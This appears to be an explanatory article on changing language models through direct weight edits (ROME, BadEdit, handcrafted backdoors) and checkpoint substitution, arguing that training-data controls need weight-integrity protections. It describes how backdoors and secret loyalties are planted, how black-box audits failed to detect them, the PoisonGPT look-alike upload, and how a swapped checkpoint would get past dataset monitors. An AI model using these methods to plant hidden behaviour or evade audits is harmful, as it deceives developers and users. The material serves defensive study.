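# Direct weight editing and checkpoint substitution: how a model can be changed without touching its training data

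## What do training-data controls check, and what do they leave unchecked?

A large language model generates text one small piece at a time, and its output depends mostly on its weights, billions of numbers that are set by training rather than by hand. Developers feed the model a huge body of text, measure how badly it predicts each next piece, and have an algorithm adjust every weight slightly to improve the prediction. Since the model learns its weights from the data, checking the data is the natural way to keep malicious behaviour out of it.

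But weights are also files, kept in storage for weeks or months while training goes on. Anyone who can write to that storage can change the model without changing the dataset that reviewers checked. One way is a direct weight edit, which changes some of the weights by calculation or by hand, outside the declared training process. Another is checkpoint substitution, which swaps a saved copy of the model, in whole or in part, for a different one.

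### One model, from raw text to deployment

Machines fail during long training runs, so the training program regularly saves a checkpoint to disk. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights, often with the state of the optimizer, the algorithm that decides how much to change each weight. The usual optimizers, the Adam family, keep two running averages for every weight, one of recent error signals and one of their squares. If the file lacks these averages, training can resume with large spikes or noisy updates, according to *LLMTailor* (2026), a paper on more efficient checkpointing. The averages also take up most of the file, according to *DataStates-LLM* (2026). *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) lists a checkpoint of 1,863 GiB for a model with 166.7 billion weights, which works out to three four-byte numbers per weight. The file also records how far the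 program had read through the data.

Few developers publish how a model moves from stage to stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, describes the whole process for a model with 32 billion weights. Pre-training covered 5.5 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) from sources such as web pages, academic papers and code. It took about 44 days, including restarts after crashes. At a restart, the program loads a checkpoint from storage and continues from there. The team then ran midtraining, a shorter stage on 100 billion tokens of higher-quality text, twice in parallel and merged the results. Merging combines the weights of several checkpoints arithmetically, typically by averaging, so the merged file holds numbers that no single training run produced. A further run let the model handle longer documents.

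Next, the team fine-tuned the model on worked examples of good answers, trying four settings side by side, and spent about half a day evaluating and merging checkpoints and confirming which one to keep. The team then trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers, a method called DPO. After that came about five days of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and an algorithm strengthens whatever led to a rewarded answer. After releasing the model, the team continued its best reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days to make an improved version.

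Each of these stages begins by loading what an earlier one left behind. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a study that re-ran the later stages of a smaller predecessor, OLMo 2 1B, sets out the handovers:

| Stage | Starting checkpoint | New checkpoint saved |
|---|---|---|
| Midtraining | End of pre-training, with optimizer state | Every 1,000 updates |
| Supervised fine-tuning | End of midtraining | Every 1,000 updates |
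| DPO | Final fine-tuned model | Every 500 updates |
| Reinforcement learning, stage 1 | Final DPO model | Every 200 steps |
| Reinforcement learning, stage 2 | Final model of stage 1 | Every 200 steps |

For the midtraining run, the experimenters downloaded the starting checkpoint and pointed a setting called the load path at their copy. That setting and the contents of the file it pointed to determined the weights the run started from.

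Before deployment, many developers also compress the model by storing each weight less precisely (quantization). *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* explains an 8-bit format in which 32 neighbouring values share one scale *s*. The paper covers its use during training, but the same principle applies here. The program divides each value *x* by *s*, rounds the result to an 8-bit number *q*, and later recovers *s* × *q*, which only approximates *x*. This reduces each block of 32 values from 64 bytes to 33. Compression therefore legitimately changes nearly every number in the file, and the servers that answer users load the changed version.

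### What the controls on data cover

Training-data controls check what a model learns from by tracking where data came from, filtering it, and reviewing and approving changes to datasets. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes a demanding version in which the developer would keep datasets on storage that nobody can overwrite, require several people to approve any modification, and log each transformation. The developer would record a source address and timestamp for each web document, and the model that generated any synthetic text. It would also occasionally plant known-bad samples to test whether the filters catch them.

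Banerjee and Aarne use "integrity" to mean that an AI system is free from secret or unauthorised modification. Confidentiality is a separate property, which means that the weights and other sensitive material stay secret. A thief who copies the weights breaches confidentiality but leaves the model working as before, whereas someone who alters the weights breaches integrity and need not take anything. A developer can be good at preventing theft and still be poor at noticing alteration, since theft depends on who can read and copy a file and alteration depends on who can write to it. Banerjee and Aarne think the field has neglected integrity. They cite a RAND report on securing model weights that gives developers a threat model and a defensive framework for theft, and know of no equivalent for tampering.

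The alteration of concern may be a backdoor or, more ambitiously, a secret loyalty. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, or trigger. Researchers measure it by the attack success rate, the share of inputs containing the trigger that produce the behaviour. A secret loyalty is an undisclosed disposition, deliberately installed, to advance a particular actor's interests. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* calls that actor the principal, and gives as examples an adversary state or an executive at an AI company. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* describes loyalties as varying in how wide a range of circumstances activates them and in how much freedom the model has to choose what to do, so a loyalty with one fixed cue and one fixed action is hardly distinguishable from a backdoor.

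An outsider can try to install such a thing through the data alone, by publishing poisoned text where a developer's web crawler will find it. An insider, meaning a person or AI agent with legitimate access to the developer's systems, has more ways to do it.

Data controls matter so much in large part because an outsider can poison training data without a break-in, and may need very little text. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models of up to 13 billion weights, and they calculate how much text an attacker would need to get past a filter. At about 1,150 tokens each, 250 documents total some 287,000 tokens. If a filter removes 99.9% of poisoned text, the attacker has to plant a thousand times as much, or 287 million tokens, which is only 0.00029% of a training set of 100 trillion tokens. This assumes that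 the count of 250, measured on small models, holds for a model hundreds of times larger, which nobody has shown. Still, the calculation explains why a developer might put most of its effort into the data and feel that even this was not enough.

### Where detection worked and where it failed

There is also experimental evidence that the data is the best place to look. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to have a secret loyalty and then tried to detect it. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-Instruct, a family of open models, at sizes of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. The trained models encourage a user towards extreme and harmful acts only when the user already shows extreme intentions and the acts would benefit one particular politician. Otherwise they behave as ordinary assistants. The training set held 60,237 synthetic conversations, including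 examples of the loyal behaviour and near misses in which the model refuses because the user is not extreme or the politician is a different one.

On fresh conversations that met both conditions, model size made no visible difference to how often the loyalty appeared. The rate was 70.0% at 1.5 billion weights, 69.5% at 7 billion and 70.0% at 32 billion. The loyalty appeared in at most 2.5% of conversations where the user lacked extreme intentions, and in at most 1% where the politician was the wrong one.

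Lamerton and Roger then ran black-box audits of the models, which examine only a model's outputs. They used five static techniques, whose prompts were written in advance, ranging from asking the model outright whom it served to writing the opening of a confession and letting the model finish it. When the auditor did not know which politician the model served, every technique had a 0% detection rate on every trained model, even if the auditor knew what kind of conversation triggered the loyalty. Telling the auditor the politician's name helped a little, with direct questioning then succeeding in 10% to 17% of attempts on the three main models. An automated auditor, an AI agent that improvises conversations, also could not reliably tell the loyal models from unmodified ones unless it knew both the name and the trigger.

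The samples are small, with 30 completions for each combination of model, technique and level of knowledge, so zero out of 30 is compatible with a true rate of several per cent. Lamerton and Roger did not try methods that examine the model's internals, and they expect some of those to do better. But the people running these audits knew that a loyalty was there and still found nothing without the name.

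The attack was much easier to detect in the dataset. Lamerton and Roger trained three further 7-billion-weight models on a roughly constant amount of poisoned conversations, diluted with increasing amounts of ordinary ones. They drew 100 conversations at random from each mixture and asked a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to rate how concerning each was as training data, on a scale from 1 to 5. The request did not mention politics or loyalty. Precision here is the share of conversations rated 5 that were poisoned.

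| Poisoned share of the data | Loyalty appears when it should | Precision of the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 61.5% | 71% (5 of 7) |
| 6.25% | 64.5% | 60% (3 of 5) |
| 3.125% | 55.5% | 33% (1 of 3) |

The monitor's precision falls because there is less poison to find, not because the monitor gets worse at recognising it. It raised exactly two false alarms in each sample, but a random hundred conversations from the thinnest mixture should contain only about three poisoned ones, and the monitor gave one its top rating. Lamerton and Roger note that one flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation, which is fair at these concentrations. If only one conversation in 100,000 were poisoned, the same false-alarm rate would mean reading about two thousand innocent conversations to find at most one poisoned one, though this is a rough extrapolation from small counts. Lamerton and Roger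 also warn that an attacker might craft poison that looks innocuous to any monitor, and Banerjee and Aarne cite a method, Phantom Transfer, whose poisoned samples get past a judge that has been told exactly how the attack works.

Under the same training set-up, a plain backdoor triggered by a fixed phrase reached 100% activation within 896 examples, while the loyalty needed the full file of about 60,000. A complicated disposition seems to need many examples, which gives a monitor many chances to notice one. Lamerton and Roger therefore call dataset monitoring a primary line of defence.

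Training-data controls can catch poisoned conversations only if those conversations pass through the developer's own pipeline. An attacker with write access could train a copy of the model elsewhere on all 60,000 conversations and replace the legitimate checkpoint with it. The monitor would find nothing wrong with the developer's dataset, because that dataset would be clean. The black-box audits would do no better than before, because they test the same weights regardless of where the training happened.

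### The argument for protecting the weights

Some notation makes the gap easier to see. Write *w* for the weights after some number *t* of updates, *s* for the optimizer state, and *d* for the next batch of data. One step of training is then

$$(w_{t+1},\ s_{t+1}) = U(w_t,\ s_t,\ d_t)$$

where *U* is the update rule, with the training code and its settings folded in. Controls on data examine the sequence of *d*'s. Whenever a program resumes from a checkpoint, though, *w* and *s* come out of a file, and if that file held other numbers the record of the *d*'s would look no different. Later training starts from the altered numbers and may or may not wear the change away.

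The case for treating training-data controls as incomplete can be put in five steps:

1. What a model does with a given input depends on its weights.
2. Training data is only one cause of the weights, and it is the only one that training-data controls inspect.
3. Other causes exist, and an attacker can bring them about in practice.
4. Examining the finished model does not reliably reveal that this has happened.
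5. Therefore the weights need protection of their own: cryptographic integrity, so that others can detect a changed file, and restricted write access to the storage that holds checkpoints.

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, but also on the software that runs it and on the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places ahead of the user's text. Banerjee and Aarne mention a swapped system prompt as a related danger. Even perfectly protected weights would therefore not guarantee a trustworthy product, though the argument does not depend on such a guarantee.

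The notation above shows that data is only one cause among several, but only experiments can show whether an attacker can exploit the others. Researchers can alter a stored association with a rank-one edit, a small calculated change to a single matrix of weights. In November 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), Microsoft researchers implanted a backdoor by modifying fewer than ten rarely active neurons, without retraining. An attacker would need write access to the stored weights, which a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system could provide. Microsoft has not seen anyone use the method in a real attack.

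Substitution requires even less ingenuity. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a self-described rough research note, distinguishes three protections: tracking all training data, auditing the trained model, and preventing anyone from swapping a widely deployed model for another. Its author suspects that frontier companies currently have only the audits. If so, the easiest way to get a secretly loyal AI is probably to swap in a model openly trained to be loyal, which involves no data poisoning.

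The claim most open to dispute is that examination cannot be relied on. Lamerton and Roger's zeros support it, but only for black-box methods. A scanner for open-weight models that Microsoft announced in February 2026 is evidence against it. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the scanner needs no prior knowledge of the trigger and keeps false alarms low, though it works best on backdoors with a fixed output. The scanner starts by extracting poisoned training text that the model has memorised. A backdoor written directly into the weights leaves no such text, so the scanner might miss it. Banerjee and Aarne rank direct weight changes below poisoned data as a threat because they expect such changes to be easy to spot, but they make an exception for swapped models.

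Microsoft also found that AI agents could pick out anomalous edits when asked to look. Kevin Kirkwood, head of information security at Exabeam, objected in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that Microsoft gave no detection or false-positive rates, and that catching experimental edits does not prove that a scanner can catch an attacker who designs around it. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a principal researcher at Microsoft, told Help Net Security that reliable detection means comparing the weights with the original, unmodified ones. A developer can do that only if it has kept a protected copy of the original and can show that nobody has altered it.

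Even if every premise is true, the argument shows only that data checks are incomplete. It gives no reason to check data less, because an attacker with no access to the developer's storage can still poison a public web page, and locking a checkpoint would not stop that. The argument also doesn't establish that the proposed protection would work. An insider who can both write and approve a checkpoint could put a valid signature on a compromised model, and whether a developer can keep those two powers separate depends on people and permissions as much as on cryptography.

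## How can one small matrix edit change what a language model says?

Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) began as a test of a theory about where language models store facts. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, reasoned that if they understood how a model stores a fact, they should be able to replace the fact by changing the right weights, without a training run. They succeeded by changing a single weight matrix. Many later editing methods build on ROME, including some that plant backdoors.

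### Where a model keeps a fact

Most language models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers. The model keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the token's hidden state, and two components in every layer add to it. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, while the feed-forward block processes each token separately. The model predicts the next word from the last token's hidden state after the final layer.

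Causal tracing identifies which hidden states matter when a model recalls a fact. It takes three runs. In the first, the model correctly continues "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", and the experimenters save every hidden state. In the second, they add random noise to the tokens that name the subject, and the probability of "Seattle" drops. In the third, they keep the noise but restore one hidden state to its saved value and let the computation continue. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that state was carrying information about the fact.

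Meng and colleagues did this with 1,000 facts on GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. The noise cut the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%. Restoring a single state in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, raised it by up to 8.7 percentage points on average. The feed-forward blocks accounted for much more of the effect at that token than attention did.

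Their explanation is that a feed-forward block works as a store of keys and values. The first of its two matrices, followed by a simple nonlinear step, turns the hidden state into a vector called the key, which represents the subject. The second matrix, *W*, turns the key into another vector, the value, which holds what the model has learned about that subject. The block adds the value to the hidden state, and attention later copies the information to the end of the sentence. If this is right, changing a fact means changing *W* so that it returns a different value for one key.

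### Calculating the change

Put all the keys that *W* already handles side by side as the columns of a matrix *K*, and the matching values as the columns of *V*. Assume that training has left *W* as the best available fit, the matrix that minimises the squared error ‖*WK* − *V*‖². Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$WKK^T = VK^T$$

The edit needs a new matrix *Ŵ* that keeps this error as small as possible while meeting one exact condition, *Ŵk\** = *v\**. Here *k\** is the key of the subject in question and *v\** is the value that will produce the new answer. The standard tool for minimising one quantity under a condition on another is a Lagrange multiplier, here a vector Λ. The quantity to minimise becomes

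$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat{W}K - V\rVert^2 - \Lambda^T(\hat{W}k_* - v_*)$$

and setting its derivative to zero gives

$$\hat{W}KK^T = VK^T + \Lambda k_*^T$$

Subtracting the first equation from this one removes *VKᵀ*. Write *C* for *KKᵀ*, which is symmetric, and assume that it has an inverse. Then

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^T$$

Putting this into the condition *Ŵk\** = *v\** settles the one remaining unknown:

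$$\Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

The numerator is the gap between the value the edit should produce and the value *W* returns now. Λ is a column vector in the direction of that gap, and it determines what the edit adds to the block's output. The row vector (*C*⁻¹*k\**)ᵀ determines how much of that addition each incoming key receives, and the denominator scales the edit so that *k\** receives the full correction. *C* summarises how heavily the stored keys use each direction, so using its inverse makes the edit act less along the heavily used directions.

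Nobody has a complete list of a model's keys, so Meng and colleagues estimated *C* from a sample of Wikipedia text. They computed *k\** by averaging over short texts that end in the subject's name. To find *v\**, they used an optimiser to adjust a trial vector until the model, with that vector in place of the block's output, predicted the new answer. A penalty discourages changes to the model's general description of the subject. The optimisation changes no weights, and no step adds a document to the model's training data.

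A two-dimensional example shows the arithmetic. Let *W* be the identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged, and let *C* = diag(4, 1), as it would be if the key (1, 0) had occurred four times and the key (0, 1) once. Suppose that *k\** = (1, 1), which *W* currently maps to (1, 1), should now give *v\** = (3, 1). Then *C*⁻¹*k\** = (0.25, 1), the denominator is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, and the gap is (2, 0), so Λ = (1.6, 0). The edited matrix is

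$$\hat{W} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1.6\\ 0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.25 & 1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1.4 & 1.6\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

The edited matrix maps (1, 1) to (1.4 + 1.6, 0 + 1) = (3, 1), as required. It also moves the common key (1, 0) to (1.4, 0), a shift of 0.4, and the rare key (0, 1) to (1.6, 1), a shift of 1.6, four times as far. An edit that ignored *C* would have shifted both keys by 1, for a total squared error of 5 over the five stored keys, against 3.2 here. The formula still causes side effects, but it puts them where they should do the least harm, judging by the model's stored keys.

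A "rank-one" change is one column vector multiplied by one row vector. A 4,096 × 16,384 matrix has about 67 million entries, but a rank-one change to it can be specified with 4,096 + 16,384 = 20,480 numbers, or about 40 kilobytes at two bytes per number. The change can still slightly alter nearly every entry of the matrix, so the edited file may differ from the original in millions of numbers. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that model editing poses safety risks, and estimate that ROME modifies at most about 1% of a model's weights. The edit doesn't slow the model down for users.

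### How well a single edit works

Meng and colleagues first tried ROME on zsRE, a question-answering collection, using 10,000 records, each with a fact to insert, a rewording of it and an unrelated fact. On GPT-2 XL, the edited model gave the new answer to the original wording in 99.8% of cases and to the rewording in 88.1%. Its accuracy on the unrelated facts stayed at 24.2%. Meng and colleagues point out that this last figure is weak evidence that the edit left other facts undamaged, because zsRE's unrelated facts are chosen at random and an edit is most likely to damage facts close to the one it changes.

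They built CounterFact to look for that kind of damage. Each of its 21,919 records replaces a true fact with a false one, for example by moving the Eiffel Tower to another city. The efficacy score is the share of edits after which the model gives the false answer a higher probability than the true one, and the paraphrase score is the same thing for rewordings. The neighbourhood score covers related subjects that the edit should leave alone, such as the Louvre, and counts how often the true answer still comes out ahead. These are the results for 2,000 records on GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights:

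| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on the change | 99.6% | 47.9% | 78.6% |
| MEND, a trained editing network | 97.4% | 53.6% | 53.9% |
| ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

Plain fine-tuning inserts the new fact but corrupts most of the neighbouring facts. Limiting the size of the change protects those facts, but the model often fails to give the new answer when the prompt is reworded. ROME loses about four points on neighbouring facts and very little else. The efficacy score is lenient because the false answer only has to become more probable than the true one, but with ROME it was more probable by an average of 99.4 percentage points on the original wording and 74.1 on paraphrases.

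An edit also affects sentences that were not part of it. After Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine in GPT-2 XL, the model produced text crediting Curie with the first vaccine. Its account of another physicist, Robert Millikan, did not change. But an edit to "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" does not carry over to "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", which needs a separate edit.

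Later work showed that the usual tests overstate the success of all editing methods. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) noticed that testers commonly feed the model the correct earlier words of an answer while it produces the later ones, and cut the output off at the correct length, neither of which happens in real use. When Yang and colleagues let the models write freely and had another language model judge the answers, average success for single edits fell from about 96% to 38.5%. That average covers six methods on Llama-2-7b-chat, and their scores varied widely. Two methods that keep new facts in a separate memory scored 1.2% and 21.6%, while a corrected version of ROME scored 58.5%. On Llama-3-8b, ROME reached 69.1% on the same kind of question and 87.7% on CounterFact. So a single ROME edit usually works even under realistic conditions, but less often than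 the early papers suggested.

### Does editing a fact show where it was?

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether ROME's success supports the theory behind it. For each of 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly, they measured how strongly causal tracing pointed to a given layer and how well a ROME edit at that layer worked. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best at the layers where tracing is strongest.

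Hase and colleagues found that tracing results did not predict editing success. At ROME's default layer the correlation was slightly negative, −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. Edits in the usual range of layers overrode many facts that tracing had placed outside that range. Hase and colleagues also tried versions of the task closer to what tracing measures. In one of them tracing did predict success to some extent, but the choice of layer still mattered far more.

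The derivation above still holds given this result, because it requires only that *W* can return a new value for a key, whether or not *W* stored the old fact. But the result weakens the idea that an edit finds a stored fact and replaces it, since the edit may instead override information held elsewhere. Anyone protecting a model therefore has reason to guard the whole weight file, because knowing where a fact seems to be stored doesn't tell them where someone could change it.

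### Repeated edits and newer models

A single ROME edit occasionally wrecked the model. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, traced these "disabling edits" to irregularities in the published code and removed them with a more stable version. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) gives two causes: the code used two different kinds of key in the same update, and the first token of a text has an unusual internal representation in the affected models.

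Damage that builds up over many edits is harder to fix. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) tested ROME on four random sets of 1,000 CounterFact facts, editing the same model repeatedly, and found both kinds of forgetting. The worked example suggests this happens because each edit shifts every key that overlaps with its row vector, and the next edit starts from the shifted matrix.

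Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) designed *AlphaEdit* to stop the accumulation. They took keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts that they wanted to preserve, found the directions those keys leave unused, known as the null space, and projected each edit onto these directions. If *K₀* holds the preserved keys and Δ is the projected change, then Δ*K₀* = 0, so *W* + Δ returns the same values for them as *W* did. ROME penalizes changes to the values of common keys, whereas AlphaEdit allows no change for the preserved keys. In the two-dimensional example both directions are in use, so AlphaEdit could make no edit. Real layers have thousands of dimensions, but hardly any are strictly unused, so Fang and colleagues also count those with very little use as unused. The guarantee is therefore approximate in practice and covers only the facts in the sample.

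Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit*", repeated the experiments and took them further. The table gives CounterFact results on Llama 3 8B, with the ROME row and the first two rows from Fang and colleagues' experiments and the last from Suresh and Hariharan's:

| Model state | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
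| AlphaEdit, 2,000 edits | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% |
| ROME, 2,000 edits | 64.4% | 61.4% | 49.4% |
| AlphaEdit, 5,000 edits | 49.0% | 49.7% | 49.5% |

CounterFact compares two answers, so a model producing noise would prefer the false one about half the time and score near 50%. AlphaEdit's results at 5,000 edits look much like that. GPT-J fell to similar levels at 5,000 edits, then scored 97.8% on efficacy at 10,000. Suresh and Hariharan could not explain this recovery and suspect it may be an artefact. They also found that AlphaEdit worked well on Qwen2.5-3B but failed on Phi-3 and Gemma-2, probably because those models arrange their layers differently.

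Results on more recent models are just as uneven. *ALOE* (Li, Xu and Xu, 2026) applied between 839 and 1,301 edits to each model. On Llama-3.1-8B, ROME lost almost all of its efficacy on CounterFact. On Qwen3-8B it planted around 98% of the new facts, but its locality, a score from 0 to 1 for leaving unrelated outputs unchanged, was 0.20 or lower. AlphaEdit was the strongest of the established methods, with efficacy above 0.98 on Llama-3.1-8B but locality between 0.33 and 0.58. The paper's own method adds a gate inside the layer so that an edit acts only on matching inputs. This raised locality to at least 0.98, but most rewordings did not open the gate. The text used to estimate the keys can also matter. *Moir* (2026) reports that editing Qwen3 in large batches with AlphaEdit, using statistics from Wikipedia, pushed scores on mathematics and coding tests almost to zero, while different statistics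 kept them near normal.

Many current models also use a structure called a mixture of experts, which makes editing harder but does not prevent it. Each layer holds many feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts per layer and uses eight at a time. An edit to one expert can change which experts the router picks in later layers, so an editor built for ordinary models may do unexpected damage. *MoEEdit* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by applying AlphaEdit's projection to each expert separately. After 1,000 edits, the method scored 99.3% on efficacy, 94.1% on paraphrases and 81.0% on neighbouring facts, compared with 84.5% on neighbouring facts for the unedited model. On another mixture-of-experts model, GPT-OSS-20B, it scored only 44.1% on paraphrases.

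A model may not use an edited fact consistently in its reasoning. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used AlphaEdit and other methods to plant false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then tested whether the model used the claim in indirect tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and argued with the model about it. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. It often planted one aspect of the claim without the rest, and the model abandoned the belief when challenged. Training on 40,000 synthetic documents written as if the claim were true worked much better, except for claims that contradicted basic knowledge.

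This fits Lamerton and Roger's finding that training a secret loyalty took about 60,000 examples. A small calculated edit seems well suited to changing a single statement but badly suited to instilling a complicated disposition. The trouble with repeated edits matters much more to a developer who wants to correct thousands of facts than to someone who wants to plant one.

### PoisonGPT

In 2023 Huynh and Hardouin, of the company Mithril Security, planted a single false fact in a language model. *PoisonGPT* describes how they used ROME to make GPT-J, which the research group EleutherAI had released openly, name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon. They put the edited model on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, under the name "EleuterAI", with one letter missing. The model gave the false answer when asked about the Moon landing but answered other questions normally. Hugging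 Face disabled the repository after the two announced what they had done.

Huynh and Hardouin's demonstration is well known for showing that an edited model can keep its benchmark scores, but they reported only one benchmark. On ToxiGen, a test concerning toxic language, the accuracy of the edited and original models differed by 0.1%. A developer relying on ToxiGen would therefore have let the model through, but the result shows little about the model's other facts, which ToxiGen doesn't test. The CounterFact results for GPT-J are better evidence, and they suggest slight damage to neighbouring facts. In *EditRisk-Bench*, Mao, Lin and colleagues (2026) found more disturbance when they planted malicious facts in newer models. ROME succeeded in 99.1% of cases on Llama3-8B, but its locality score was only 41.7%. Comparing an edited model's answers with the original's might therefore reveal an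 edit that a general benchmark misses.

Mithril also had a commercial interest, since it was about to launch a tool for proving where models come from. Huynh called the episode "mostly an educational example with little impact" in a news report held by the AI Incident Database. GPT-J was not a powerful model even then. Hugging Face lets only EleutherAI's administrators upload under EleutherAI's real name, so the deception depended on users overlooking a missing letter. An attacker who could change EleutherAI's own copy of the weights would not have needed a misspelled name.

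## Can a backdoor be written into weights without poisoned training data?

PoisonGPT gave its false answer to anyone who asked about the Moon landing. A backdoor has to be more selective. It must activate on nearly every input that contains the trigger, whatever else the input is about, and on no others. Training on enough poisoned examples can produce this selectivity, and for some years researchers assumed that an attacker had no other way to get it.

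### Weights set by hand

Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022) showed in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that an attacker can add a backdoor to an image classifier by editing its weights directly after training, without poisoning the training data. Earlier attackers had poisoned the training data or the training code and left the training algorithm to find weights that produced the backdoor.

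An attacker can write a backdoor directly into a model's weights because neurons can perform logical operations. A neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and passes on the total, often replacing a negative total with zero. With that replacement, a neuron that adds two inputs, each 0 or 1, and then subtracts 1 will output 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, which is a logical AND. Hong and colleagues built AND, OR and NOT from one neuron each, and combinations of these can express any rule of the form "if the trigger is there, give this answer". Adding the rule to a network whose weights already do something useful is harder, but trained networks contain neurons that hardly affect the output on ordinary inputs, so an attacker can reuse some of them with little loss of accuracy.

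The experiments covered four image datasets (handwritten digits, house numbers, small photographs of objects, and faces of public figures) and four network designs. Every edited model had an attack success rate above 96%, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by 3% at most. The attack needed 50 to 250 sample images, which did not have to come from the training set. The poisoning attacks used for comparison altered 5% to 20% of the training images. On the object photographs, hand editing reached 100% success with 50 images, while poisoning needed at least 1,000 to do about as well. An edit took a few minutes on the simpler networks and an hour on the face-recognition network.

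This shows that a backdoor can be written directly into weights, but it is limited evidence about language models. An image classifier picks one label from a short list, so the backdoor only has to raise one score, whereas a language model writes long passages in which every token depends on the ones before it. Hong and colleagues still generalized from their result, comparing a trained network to a compiled program, in which no automatic tool can find every hidden function. They suggested that a company training a model for someone else should have to prove how it did so.

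### A backdoor as an edited association

ROME changes the value that a weight matrix returns for one key. In *BadEdit*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) noticed that a backdoor has a similar form, with the trigger as the key and the attacker's chosen output as the value. But a trigger can appear in any sentence, and the model represents it differently each time, so one key isn't enough. BadEdit therefore uses several keys, taken from different sentences, and includes clean versions of the same sentences to preserve the model's ordinary answers.

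BadEdit's calculation starts from 15 examples of a task and copies of them that contain the trigger and the wrong answer. The copies are technically poisoned examples, but they stay on the attacker's machine and never enter the developer's training set.

For comparison, Li and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on poisoned data in the conventional way. Both backdoors make the model label film reviews as negative. The table also shows how the model's score changed on CoQA, an unrelated test of answering questions about a passage.

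| Method | Examples | Attack success | Change in CoQA score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 15 | 73.7% | −24.9% | 200 seconds |
| Fine-tuning | 150 | 89.5% | −27.1% | 0.2 hours |
| Fine-tuning | 1,500 | 97.4% | −26.3% | 0.5 hours |
| Fine-tuning | 67,349 | 99.4% | −29.0% | 2.2 hours |
| BadEdit | 15 | 100% | −0.4% | 120 seconds |

Fine-tuning needed well over a thousand examples to come close to BadEdit's success rate. The damage from fine-tuning seems to matter more in practice, because a model that loses a quarter of its score on an unrelated task would attract attention. But this was a crude form of fine-tuning, and later methods do better. The fixed-phrase backdoor that Lamerton and Roger trained needed fewer than 1,000 examples. With about that many examples, it also fired on up to 21% of inputs without the trigger, and this rate took about 16,000 examples to fall to 1%.

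On GPT-J, a model four times as large as GPT-2 XL, BadEdit took 380 seconds. Its success rate was at least 96.4% across both models and four tasks (film reviews, news topics, factual questions and opinions), and most of the backdoors kept working after further fine-tuning. The edits changed 2% to 3% of the weights. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that BadEdit was also tested on Llama-2-13B.

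Some of the evidence that the edit did not harm normal performance is weaker than it looks. Without worked examples in the prompt, the clean GPT-2 XL labelled only 57.8% of film reviews correctly, barely better than guessing between two labels, so it had little ability to lose. With worked examples, it scored 86.1% both before and after the edit, which is more convincing. The backdoor also had to produce only simple outputs, such as a label, the name of a language or a negative tone. According to *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* (2026), earlier weight-editing backdoors often control only the first words of an answer, so the model starts by agreeing to a harmful request and then refuses it.

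### Seven neurons in an AI agent

If the model runs as an agent, an attacker may need only a few words of output from it, because the software around the model carries out the commands it writes. A short command can start a much longer program that runs outside the model. The harm depends on the agent's permissions and hardly at all on the size of the edit.

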